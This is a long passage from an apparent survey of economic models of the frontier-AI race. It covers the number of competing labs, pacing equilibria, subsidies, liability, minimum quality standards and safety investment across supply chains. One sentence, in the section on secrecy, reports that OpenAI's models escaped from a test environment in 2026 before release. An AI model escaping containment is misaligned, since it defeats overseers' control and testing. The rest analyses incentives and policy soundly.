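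Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A firm that stays out of the race still suffers if there is a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. They think this helps to explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Those executives also have a selfish reason to want regulation, because a rule that slows every firm can leave them all better off, as the fine on both firms did in the earlier two-firm game.

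Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical size, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number is above it. The likely reason is that firms expect different outcomes from the race on each side of that size. Below it, a firm expects to gain when the race ends. Extra resources bring that gain closer, so the firm has more to lose from doom and spends part of the extra on safety. Above it, a firm expects to lose, most probably because a rival finishes first. Richer rivals bring that loss closer, and the firm's best defence is to finish before them, so it puts a disproportionate share of the extra into speed.

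This makes limits on computing power a risky policy to apply without looking at the market. They slow firms down and make the eventual system safer in a crowded race, but with two or three firms they may slow the race while leaving each firm too little computing power for safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that two other policies can help in some circumstances. One is a way for a firm to commit credibly to going slowly, which should lead its rivals to slow down too. The other is a publicly funded project that enters the race and puts safety ahead of speed, which gives society a safer potential winner and makes private firms more cautious.

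In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding labs raises the danger even though each lab keeps its own computing power instead of sharing a fixed pool. The chance of catastrophe in the baseline scenario is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the direction agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

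One of them reached a different result in an earlier model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studies players who each choose how far to push an unsafe activity without knowing the threshold beyond which it threatens them all. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. So a regulator cannot assume that a merger between AI developers would make them safer just because they are in a race. The effect depends on whether the danger comes from thinly spread safety budgets or from a common limit that any developer might cross.

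### When one developer worries more than the other

Most race models give every firm the same attitude to disaster. Jensen and colleagues let the attitudes differ and ask which firm an outsider should help. In their model, firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total performance. Performance p and safety s are

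p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ),

where X_p and X_s are the computing power spent on each. A and B measure how productive that spending is, and α and β measure how quickly its returns diminish. The exponent θ is the strength of the safety-performance trade-off: the higher it is, the more work it takes to keep a better system safe. Safety is measured as odds, so s = 3 means a 3 in 4 chance that the firm causes no disaster.

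Cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety. If α and β are both 0.5 and a firm buys four times as much computing power for both performance and safety, its performance doubles. With θ = 0.5, its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41%. With θ = 1.5, they fall by 29%, because the better system needs more extra safety work than the firm has bought. Jensen and colleagues find that when the firms are identical, a higher price for computing power makes the outcome safer exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Whether more resources are dangerous depends on the technology in this model and on the number of firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, though both could matter at once.

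Next they suppose that one firm expects more harm to itself from a disaster than its rival does, and so worries more. An outsider, such as a government or a cloud company, can offer one of the two firms cheaper computing power. Under many parameter values, the outcome is safer if the less worried firm gets the subsidy, even though the more worried firm is the obvious choice.

The reason is how the firm without the subsidy responds. If the worried firm gets the subsidy, its rival falls behind and cuts corners to catch up, and the worried firm's extra safety spending may not make up for that. If the less worried firm gets it, that firm moves ahead, feels less pressure and can spend more on safety. The worried firm is then behind, but it cuts less than its rival would have because it fears a disaster more. In one example, a disaster costs one firm twice as much as the other, and the subsidised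 firm pays half price. Subsidising the less worried firm is then safer however strong the trade-off is. But in another example, where safety spending is ten times as productive and performance spending half as productive, subsidising the worried firm is safer when the trade-off is strong.

A firm may also be concerned because it believes safety is hard to achieve. Jensen and colleagues find that if only the winner can cause a disaster and one firm thinks safety takes almost no effort, it is better to help the other firm. An overconfident firm has no reason to use its lead to take precautions it thinks are unnecessary. Helping the other firm is no longer reliably better if the firms' beliefs are closer together, or if any firm in the race can cause a disaster.

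That last assumption can greatly change the overall chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose a careful firm has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, a careless one has a 50% chance, and the careful one has an 80% chance of winning. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the overall chance of safety is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If both firms can cause one whoever wins, it is 90% × 50% = 45%, and helping the careful firm win does not by itself reduce the danger from the careless one.

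These results come from solving the model by computer at many sets of values, so they are patterns that have not been proved to hold in general. They also exclude a developer that cares only about safety and would not cut it to win. A more robust result is that a large enough subsidy to either firm makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rival can no longer compete. This result still assumes that the value of the prize is fixed. If a stronger system were worth more in itself, the subsidised firm would have a reason to keep pushing for performance after its rival had dropped out.

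Polborn's model gives less reason for hope about a careful firm racing a careless one. All players end up at the same level of unsafe activity, even if winning is worth more to some than to others, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. If the model is right, a promise by the most cautious developer would have no effect unless the least cautious one also changed.

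### A catastrophe too large to matter

One might expect that a bad enough disaster would stop any race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not, if everyone suffers it equally. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other. Deployment costs I, and AGI is worth V if it is safe, which it is with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. The follower gets a share S of the value, and the leader gets the rest. The expected payoffs are

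leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player therefore prefers to lead whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But leading is profitable only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose.

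If I = 10, π = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 100, a player wants to lead when AGI is worth more than 20, but expects a profit only when it is worth more than 120. If it is worth 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50, so both try to lead. If a disaster is ten times as costly, players still want to lead when AGI is worth more than 20, but it must be worth more than 1,020 for them to expect a profit, so their behaviour is irrational over a wider range of values.

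Tan's argument assumes that if one player waits, the rival deploys now at the same level of safety. Two frightened players would prefer that neither deployed yet, especially as Tan also assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research. Tan replies that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whom Tan cites, model the choice before a race begins, and find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), mentioned earlier, gives a similar result. Tan's result is best read as applying to players who no longer believe that a rival might wait.

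A developer that thinks itself safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 50% and its rival's at 45%. Deploying first would then also reduce the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 when D is 100. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It halves how much AGI must be worth to the developer for it to want to lead, from 20 to 10. If D is 200, the developer would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

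In this model, a larger disaster makes the developer speed up. Tan says the chief executives of Anthropic and xAI have justified joining the race by the need for a safer or better-intentioned competitor. The model can apply even if they are sincere and right about their rivals. But if both developers believe they are the safer one, both speed up, and at least one of them is mistaken.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize, for instance through a promise to give away part of any enormous profit. With the original numbers (D = 100), the suicide region disappears once the follower's share reaches about 45%, because coming second is then almost as good as coming first. The second is to make the leader alone liable for a disaster. Tan calculates that the liability would need to be 2D, the combined loss of the two players. Nobody could collect it after a catastrophe that destroyed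 the courts, but Tan argues that it could still deter developers, who cannot know in advance whether a failure will be survivable.

### Who suffers from the disaster

The race models differ in who can cause a disaster and what it costs the firms.

| Model | Who can cause the disaster | What it costs the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner | Every team gets 0, as if its most hated rival had won |
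| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A firm that reaches AGI | Every firm suffers, in the race or out of it |
| Jensen and colleagues | Any firm, or only the winner | Each firm pays its own cost, which may differ from its rivals' |
| Tan | The first to deploy | Both players pay the same amount |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Any lab | Every lab loses all it had at stake |

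In all five models, a disaster hurts even the firms that did not cause it, but the risk of one can still deter them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the runner-up can overtake the leader only by being less safe, which makes a disaster more likely, and fear of that disaster sometimes stops the runner-up from trying. In Tan's basic model, the two players are equally safe, so overtaking adds no risk that would deter a player from attempting it.

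*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to measure how much shared harm matters compared with the prize. In its model, a lab ignores how its speed affects the other labs' chances of survival, and arriving early improves its chance of winning the prize. In the baseline, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance would fall to 33% if each lab had to count all the danger its research adds, and to 12% if arriving early no longer helped a lab to win. A common rule on speed, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would lower it to 6%. The prize therefore matters more than the shared harm in this scenario, though the two reinforce each other and the figures depend on an assumed speed of racing.

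The same paper tests a rule that governs only safety spending. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The labs use some of the added safety to go faster, raising the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. A minimum safety share that doesn't limit speed therefore helps less than its designers might expect, even when it covers every lab.

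None of the models counts harm to people outside the race as a loss to the firms. Tan's ideal planner counts only the two players' losses, and the common rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* leaves out consumers and everyone else without a stake in a lab. A rule that was best for the developers would therefore still allow more risk than the public would want.

Many ordinary failures mostly hurt the firm responsible, for example through a lawsuit, a recall or a lost contract. Losses of this kind do affect the comparison between leading and following. In Tan's example, if the loss of 100 fell only on the player that deployed, the value at which it wanted to lead would rise from 20 to 120.

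## Models in which rivals slow down without being forced to

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange because it suggests that firms may want to slow down, but only if their rivals do too. The players in Tan's model cannot act on such a preference, because each assumes that the other will keep going. If developers can observe each other and adjust, a firm that slows down might lead others to do the same.

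The same two economists develop this idea in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which appeared in September 2026, the month several AI executives called for slower development.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

At every moment, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and each firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. Safety research and public institutions also progress at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Their progress sets a safety threshold, the highest level of capability that carries no danger. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time. The rate at which it strikes, called the hazard, may rise as that firm gets further past the threshold.

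A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, whichever firm went too far. Harm to anyone else does not count. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns profits at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

A firm's profits therefore rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance by the same amount. Each firm can make its product safer only by going more slowly, and neither can speed up the threshold.

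A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on both firms' positions. Two tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are already a little above it, they pause until the threshold catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race somewhat further and then wait for its rival, so a leader that paces gives up its lead.

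### Three ranges of risk

Suppose α is 0.30, β is 0.25, the discount rate is 0.10 and g is 0.5. The hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and both firms start on the threshold. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β = 0.05. If both pace, profits grow at half that rate, 0.025, but a disaster never occurs.

A stream of profits that starts at 1 and grows steadily is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. A constant hazard has the same effect as extra discounting, so the two outcomes are worth

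both pace: 1/(0.10 − 0.025) = 13.3

both race: 1/(0.10 + λ − 0.05) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing once λ is above 0.025.

| Hazard λ | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 13.3 | Racing only |
| 0.05 | 10 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 4 | 13.3 | Pacing only |

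If a period is a year, a hazard of 0.05 means a 39% chance of disaster within ten years of racing.

In general, the boundaries between the ranges are (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.025 here, and (1 − g)α, which is 0.15. The first is the profit growth that each firm loses when both slow down from full speed to g. The second is what a firm loses by slowing down alone, and it is six times as large because the rival's progress keeps reducing the firm's profits. The middle range of dangers, where the firms may race against their joint interest, exists only because of β, and it widens as each firm's progress takes more business from the other.

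When the hazard is above 0.15, a firm that is ahead does better by slowing down, even against a rival that always races. A leader on the threshold can remove the danger completely by slowing down until the rival catches up, and at a high enough hazard this period of safety is worth more than the lead.

Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because firms give up less by holding back when the threshold moves nearly as fast as they could. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.01 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.10 moves from the middle range to the range where only pacing is an equilibrium.

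### Why a shared preference is not enough

At a hazard of 0.05, each firm gets 13.3 if both pace and 10 if both race, so both prefer joint pacing. But suppose firm A expects firm B to race regardless. If A paces, B pulls ahead and B's capability determines the hazard, so A still faces all of it. A's profits also shrink by about 10% a period, which makes its prospects worth 1/(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 4. Racing is worth 10, so A does better to race. B reasons the same way about A, and both race.

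Pacing is an equilibrium at this hazard because the threat of a race keeps both firms slow. If A could race while B kept pacing, A's growing lead would be worth far more than 13.3. But B would see A pull ahead and start racing too, which would leave A with 10. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* extends this result to many other profit functions, including ones that differ between the firms. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, the threat of a race can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers pacing to racing at every stage.

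In the middle range, the model does not determine which equilibrium the firms reach. That depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Non-binding public statements like those of Hassabis and Amodei could therefore matter if rivals believe them.

Pacing may also come too late. Firms already above the threshold remain in danger while they wait for it to catch up. At a hazard of 0.05, waiting is worthwhile for two tied firms only if they are within about 2.3 units of the threshold, or 4.6 periods' worth of safety progress. If they are further above it, they race even under the pacing strategy.

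The most profitable form of cooperation is not always the safest. In another equilibrium with these numbers, the firms take turns at risky development, and both earn more than they would by pacing. An agreement that suits the developers could therefore carry a risk of disaster.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues had already listed what makes this kind of cooperation likely. They start from a two-firm game like the one with the fines. Let p be a firm's confidence that its rival will be careful. Its payoff is a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. The firm will be careful if

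p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Each letter gives one condition, and most have a counterpart in the pacing model.

| Condition | What it means | What helps in the pacing model |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is high | Each firm expects the other to pace |
| Shared upside | a is high | Safety research is fast, so pacing costs little growth |
| Low exposure | b is not much worse than d | A careful firm soon notices a rival's race and can respond |
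| Low advantage | c is low | The rival responds before the careless firm has built a lead |
| Shared downside | d is low | The hazard is high |

Askell and colleagues use a single round of play for simplicity and expect repeated contact to make cooperation easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports this for the case where each firm immediately sees the other's capability. A careful firm can then drop its restraint as soon as its rival does, so it risks almost nothing by starting out careful.

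### What secrecy changes

In practice, firms see the AI models their rivals release but not the ones still in the lab. In a second version of the pacing model, each advance stays hidden for a fixed period before release. A firm can then race unseen for that period and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds.

The next table applies the five conditions to this version, with a hazard of 0.05. It compares a firm that races from the start with one that paces until it sees its rival racing. The table omits joint pacing and joint racing, which remain worth 13.3 and 10 at any lag.

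| Lag before a rival can see an advance | Pacing against a racer | Racing against a pacer | Confidence needed to pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | none |
| 1 period | 8.7 | 11.3 | 39% |
| 2 periods | 7.6 | 12.6 | 75% |
| 2.6 periods | 7.1 | 13.3 | 100% |

Secrecy raises the careful firm's exposure and the careless firm's advantage, so a firm needs more and more trust in its rival to justify pacing as the lag grows. Once the lag exceeds 2.6 periods, racing is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to pace. The longest lag at which pacing can remain an equilibrium rises steeply with the hazard, from about half a period at 0.03 to about nine periods at 0.10. At hazards of 0.15 and above, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag, although joint racing is also one.

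*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work, and names METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Askell and colleagues also recommend joint safety research, as far as antitrust law allows it, and more openness, introduced step by step so that a firm gains little by cheating at any one step. Tan is less hopeful about such checks. He argues that they are likely to slow the race during development but make it unstable near the end, when one side might break away, unless the winner has to share the prize.

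In this version of the model, a hidden system endangers nobody until its release. That assumption probably makes secrecy look less harmful than it is. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in 2026 before any release, so a race could do damage while it was still secret.

Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always help firms stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Each firm also fears that the other may never stop. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival soon follows. But a firm also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops.

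Suppose that each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example sees only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If monitoring has an average delay of three periods, both firms stopping at once can be an equilibrium. With a delay of one period it cannot, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a delay of half a period, a firm benefits from stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse before a larger one made them better. An 8% chance is enough for firms to stop only because the example is extremely dangerous, with a disaster expected after one period of racing.

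### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* measures the incentive to race by the smallest reduction in danger for which a lab would accept a month's delay. The reduction is a percentage of the total hazard added up over the whole race, not of the probability of catastrophe. It would be 0.25% for each month of delay under a common rule on speed, but it is about 8.3% for each of three racing labs. The 8.3% has three parts.

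| Part of the incentive | Size, % a month |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | 0.25 |
| Harm to others: a lab counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.50 |
| The contest: arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the prize | 7.5 |

Because each lab counts only a third of the danger, a delay has to remove three times as much of it to seem worthwhile, which raises the required reduction from 0.25% to 0.75%. Competition for the prize accounts for the rest of the increase. In the calibrated version, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The labs as a group gain nothing from racing, since one of them will win the prize however fast they all go.

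The 7.5% comes from the calibration, not from market measurements. The calibration assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, then makes the contest just strong enough to explain that share. The exercise does show that discounting and harm to others could not explain such a fast race by themselves.

The contest's share of the resulting risk is less clear-cut because it depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the 75% chance of catastrophe in the race and the 6% chance under the common rule. Removing it after removing the harm to others closes only 39%. The average is 65%. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and harm to others accounts for the larger share.

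Voluntary restraint looks much less promising in this model. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it covered all three labs. If the prize were smaller relative to what each lab would keep anyway, rivals could even respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up. A pledge by all three would not last, because each would gain by breaking it. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race either, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

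The two papers differ mainly because of what firms can do in each model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab picks one level of research for the whole race, so no lab can punish another for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is possible because labs can punish each other in this way. Real developers can certainly change speed in response to a rival, but it is much more doubtful that they can see enough of what the rival is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is the better guide only if they can.

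The labs in the November paper would slow down voluntarily if every lab published its research findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each lab's work would move all of them closer to both the prize and the danger, so they would choose the same pace as under the common rule. This is a limiting case, because real publication is late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read it too. Still, it suggests that openness can slow development as well as spread dangerous technology.

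### When one firm doubts the danger or has less to lose

All the calculations so far assume that the two firms have the same view of the danger and the same stake in avoiding it. Pacing is an equilibrium only if both firms prefer it, so one firm with a different view or stake can change the outcome.

Suppose firm A estimates the hazard at 0.05 and firm B estimates it at 0.01. B values joint racing at 16.7 and joint pacing at 13.3, so it races. A would then get 10 by racing or 4 by pacing alone, so it races too. A has relaxed its standard without changing its estimate of the hazard, and it would go back to pacing if B did.

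A firm that would lose less in a disaster behaves like one that thinks a disaster is less likely. If B would keep 60% of its value after a disaster, perhaps because it has other businesses or because the law shields it from liability, it treats a hazard of 0.05 as though it were 0.02. Racing is then worth 14.3 to B, more than pacing. Exempting one firm from liability could therefore end a slowdown that both firms would otherwise have kept up, even if the exempt firm knew exactly how dangerous the race was.

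Askell and colleagues expected misjudgments of risk to make both companies less likely to cooperate. The less cautious company sees less harm in not cooperating. The cautious one becomes less confident that anyone will follow its example, and has more to fear if the other gets ahead. They therefore recommend spreading accurate information about the risks. In the pacing model, accurate information could be enough, because B would agree to pace once it estimated the hazard to be above 0.025. Tan predicts that even a real but limited disaster would fail as a warning, because the winner's prize would be as large as before.

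Rivals who agree about the danger may still act differently if one of them is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two superpowers, though the reasoning carries over to firms. Each side either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or takes full precautions, which slow it down but make a win safe. When the two are level and the loser gets nothing, the formulas give the same three ranges as the pacing model. Both sides race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Both hold back if the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, and in between either outcome is possible.

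When one side has a clear lead, it may take full precautions while the other side races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides behaved alike, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then takes full precautions whatever the other side does, because it will probably win anyway and has a lot to lose. The laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both had raced. Roussel and colleagues leave the effect of unequal beliefs about the danger for future work, so the laggard in their model races only because it is behind.

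## Models in which buyers pay for safety and rules bind part of the supply chain

In the race and pacing models, firms hold back only because a disaster would hurt them too. Most failures of AI products are much smaller. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer wrong advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency might lose the customer or pay a fine. If business customers bear such losses, a provider can charge them more for a safer model, as in the earlier bank example. How much safety this produces depends on what buyers can see, who does the safety work, and which firms the rules cover.

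### When buyers cannot see what they are paying for

A buyer who wants a safe product has to be able to recognise one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when only sellers know the quality. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to buyers, who therefore refuse to pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, and the rest are worth only about 0.56 to buyers. The same happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

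The problem is worse for AI than for used cars, because a car's quality is already fixed when its owner sells it, whereas an AI developer chooses how much to spend on safety. If buyers judge every chatbot by the average safety of all chatbots, a developer that makes its chatbot safer pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies. A brand works because disappointed customers can leave. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen 1989) builds on Klein and Leffler's idea that sellers keep quality high when prices are far enough above costs to make future sales worth protecting. As an invented example, suppose a careful chatbot costs 6 a year per customer to run and a careless one costs 4. Customers notice carelessness after a year and leave, and the interest rate is 10%. At a price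 of 7, a careful firm earns 1 a year indefinitely, which is worth 11 today, while a careless firm earns 3 once. At a price of 6.1, the careful firm's earnings are worth 1.1 today, while the careless firm earns 2.1. A firm stays careful only if the price is at least 6.2.

Kranton (2003) argues in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* that competition can push the price below that level. Safety could then fall even if all competitors face identical rules. Kranton sees a role for industry associations that set standards and punish members who break them. But a brand offers no protection when the harm falls on people who never bought the product, because customers then have no reason to leave.

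Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, simulated a market of this kind with 330 people. In each of 30 rounds, participants either judged a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review themselves or handed the case to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Without information about the systems, people used AI too much when bad systems were common and too little when they were rare. Other participants saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. The score helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. It helped less when nine systems in ten were bad, because three of the four systems with high scores were then bad.

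Those participants learned after every round whether the answer was right. A bank that buys a model may wait years for a rare failure to show how safe the model is, so the experiment probably understates the problem.

### What a minimum standard changes

A safety floor can help buyers who cannot judge quality if the regulator can judge it. If a regulator in Akerlof's example bans the sale of cars with a quality below 1, the remaining cars have an average quality of 1.5 and are worth 2.25 to buyers. Even the owner of the best car wants only 2, so all the remaining cars sell. The owners of the best cars gain from the rule even though their cars already met it.

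A floor also changes how firms compete when buyers can see quality perfectly. In Ronnen (1991), *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, firms first spend money on quality and then compete on price. They choose different quality levels because similar products would force them to cut prices. A floor brings the low-quality firm closer to its rival. The high-quality firm already meets the floor, but it raises its quality to restore part of the gap. Because the gap is still smaller than before, prices fall relative to quality and every buyer is better off. Ronnen adds that the case for a floor is stronger when a better product also benefits people other than the buyer, as safety products do.

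Requiring the laxest firm to meet a higher standard also leads the strictest firm to raise its own. But the benefit depends on firms competing on price. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) finds that a mild minimum standard lowers total welfare when firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Under the formulas in Napel and Oldehaver (2009), *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, a floor that raises the weaker firm's quality by a third leads the stronger firm to raise its own by only about 0.5%. Buyers as a group gain 8%, while profits fall by 21% at the stronger firm and 10% at the weaker one. The combined total for buyers and firms falls by 2%. This total excludes harm to outsiders, so a floor that prevented enough of that harm would still be worthwhile. Napel and Oldehaver also find that a floor can make it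 harder for the firms to collude, which may outweigh the loss.

It is unclear whether AI firms compete on price or on quantity. Providers publish prices, but a provider short of computing power cannot serve every customer a low price would attract, and firms that commit to a capacity in advance behave more like firms that choose quantities. The effect of a minimum quality standard depends on the kind of competition and on the number of firms. Pezzino, in a discussion paper from the University of Manchester, finds that a standard raises average quality when three firms compete on quantity, in contrast to earlier results for more than two firms competing on price.

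### A provider whose customers pay for accidents

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models a provider that sells access to one AI model to several competing downstream firms, which bear all the costs of accidents. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much of its own safety data to add and, finally, how much to produce.

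A firm's safety level is N = k + n^ρ. Here k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's, counting the safety of the untreated model as 1. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because general data are less useful for a firm's particular task. Accidents cost the firm Ab/N^β, where b is the accident cost that more data could remove, A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and β is how quickly data prevent accidents. If each unit of the firm's own data costs λ, it spends

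k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The firm aims for a safety level of k_m and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. Suppose Ab is 100 and both β and λ are 1. A level of 10 costs the firm 10 in accidents and 10 in data. Levels of 8 and 12 cost slightly more in total, so the firm aims for 10. Hidden quality weakens safety in this model too. If customers and courts could trace only a quarter of the accidents to the firm, b would fall to a quarter of its value and the firm would aim for 5.

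Tsoy finds that competition makes downstream firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, but some of the extra sales are taken from rivals and so don't benefit the industry as a whole. The table shows the effect for ten firms, using the same numbers and varying only how similar their products are.

| Similarity of products (0 to 1) | Safety level each firm chooses | Level that maximises industry profit |
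|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9.3 | 3.2 |

Competing firms choose more safety than a cartel would, but less than the same firms would if their products did not compete, so this result does not show that competition makes products safer. Competition reduces each firm's sales and margins, so the firm gains less from cutting its accident costs. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports a related effect. In its model, stronger price competition makes downstream firms use less data to adapt a provider's model, because lower prices reduce the return on quality.

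### Why the provider does too little

The provider's safety data help every downstream firm, but the provider receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it has the same bargaining power as each of the ten firms, ρ is 0.5, its data cost the same as theirs, and it charges a flat subscription. It then collects 6.25 units of data, which add 2.5 to each firm's safety level. Given how the firms behave, 25 units would be best for the industry, adding 5 to each firm's level. The firms would pay for the extra data together, but each bargains separately. If the provider charges by usage instead, it invests even less.

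In this example, each firm aims for 10 and makes up any shortfall left by the provider, so the provider's underinvestment leaves products equally safe but raises the total cost from 74 to about 80. The provider's choice determines safety only when it has so many customers that its data alone exceed what any of them would want. Competition among the customers then pushes the provider to spend more, but it has less reason to spend because it receives only part of the benefit.

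A floor on one part of the chain can therefore have little effect. If a regulator made the provider collect 25 units, the firms would cut their own data and keep safety at 10. The rule would save money, but it would not make the products safer unless it required more than 100 units. A floor of 12 on the downstream firms would raise safety to 12. Larger fines for accidents would also raise safety, since they increase b. Tsoy proves that neither floor can lower safety in this model, although a very strict one could make the firms give up AI or drive the provider out of the market.

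Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would change only the fee, because the provider would pass on the cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is less hopeful. It applies the economics of accident law and warns that any party not exposed to losses will tend to underinvest in preventing them. In Tsoy's model, bargaining over fees gives the provider some exposure even if the law does not. But fees can pass on only losses that someone in the chain already bears.

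An appendix lets the downstream firms differ, so the model can show the effect of a law that exempts one of them from fines. The exempt firm has less to lose from accidents and spends less on preventing them. A firm's best safety level in this model does not depend on its rivals' levels, so the rivals react only to the sales they lose. If two firms have a product similarity of 0.5, and the exemption halves one firm's cost per sale (excluding the cost of accidents that data could prevent) from 0.2 to 0.1 of the highest price any buyer would pay, the other firm aims for a safety level about 2% lower. This calculation assumes small cost differences, and a larger one could force the firm without the exemption out of the market.

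### A weak rule that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a rule covering only the downstream firm can make the product less safe. In their model, one provider raises a product's safety level from 0 to s₀, and one downstream firm then raises it to s₁. Customers can see the final level and pay more for a safer product. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, multiplied by a cost coefficient.

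Suppose that customers pay 2 for each unit of safety, that both cost coefficients are 1 and that the firms split the revenue equally. Their payoffs are

provider: s₁ − s₀²

downstream firm: s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)².

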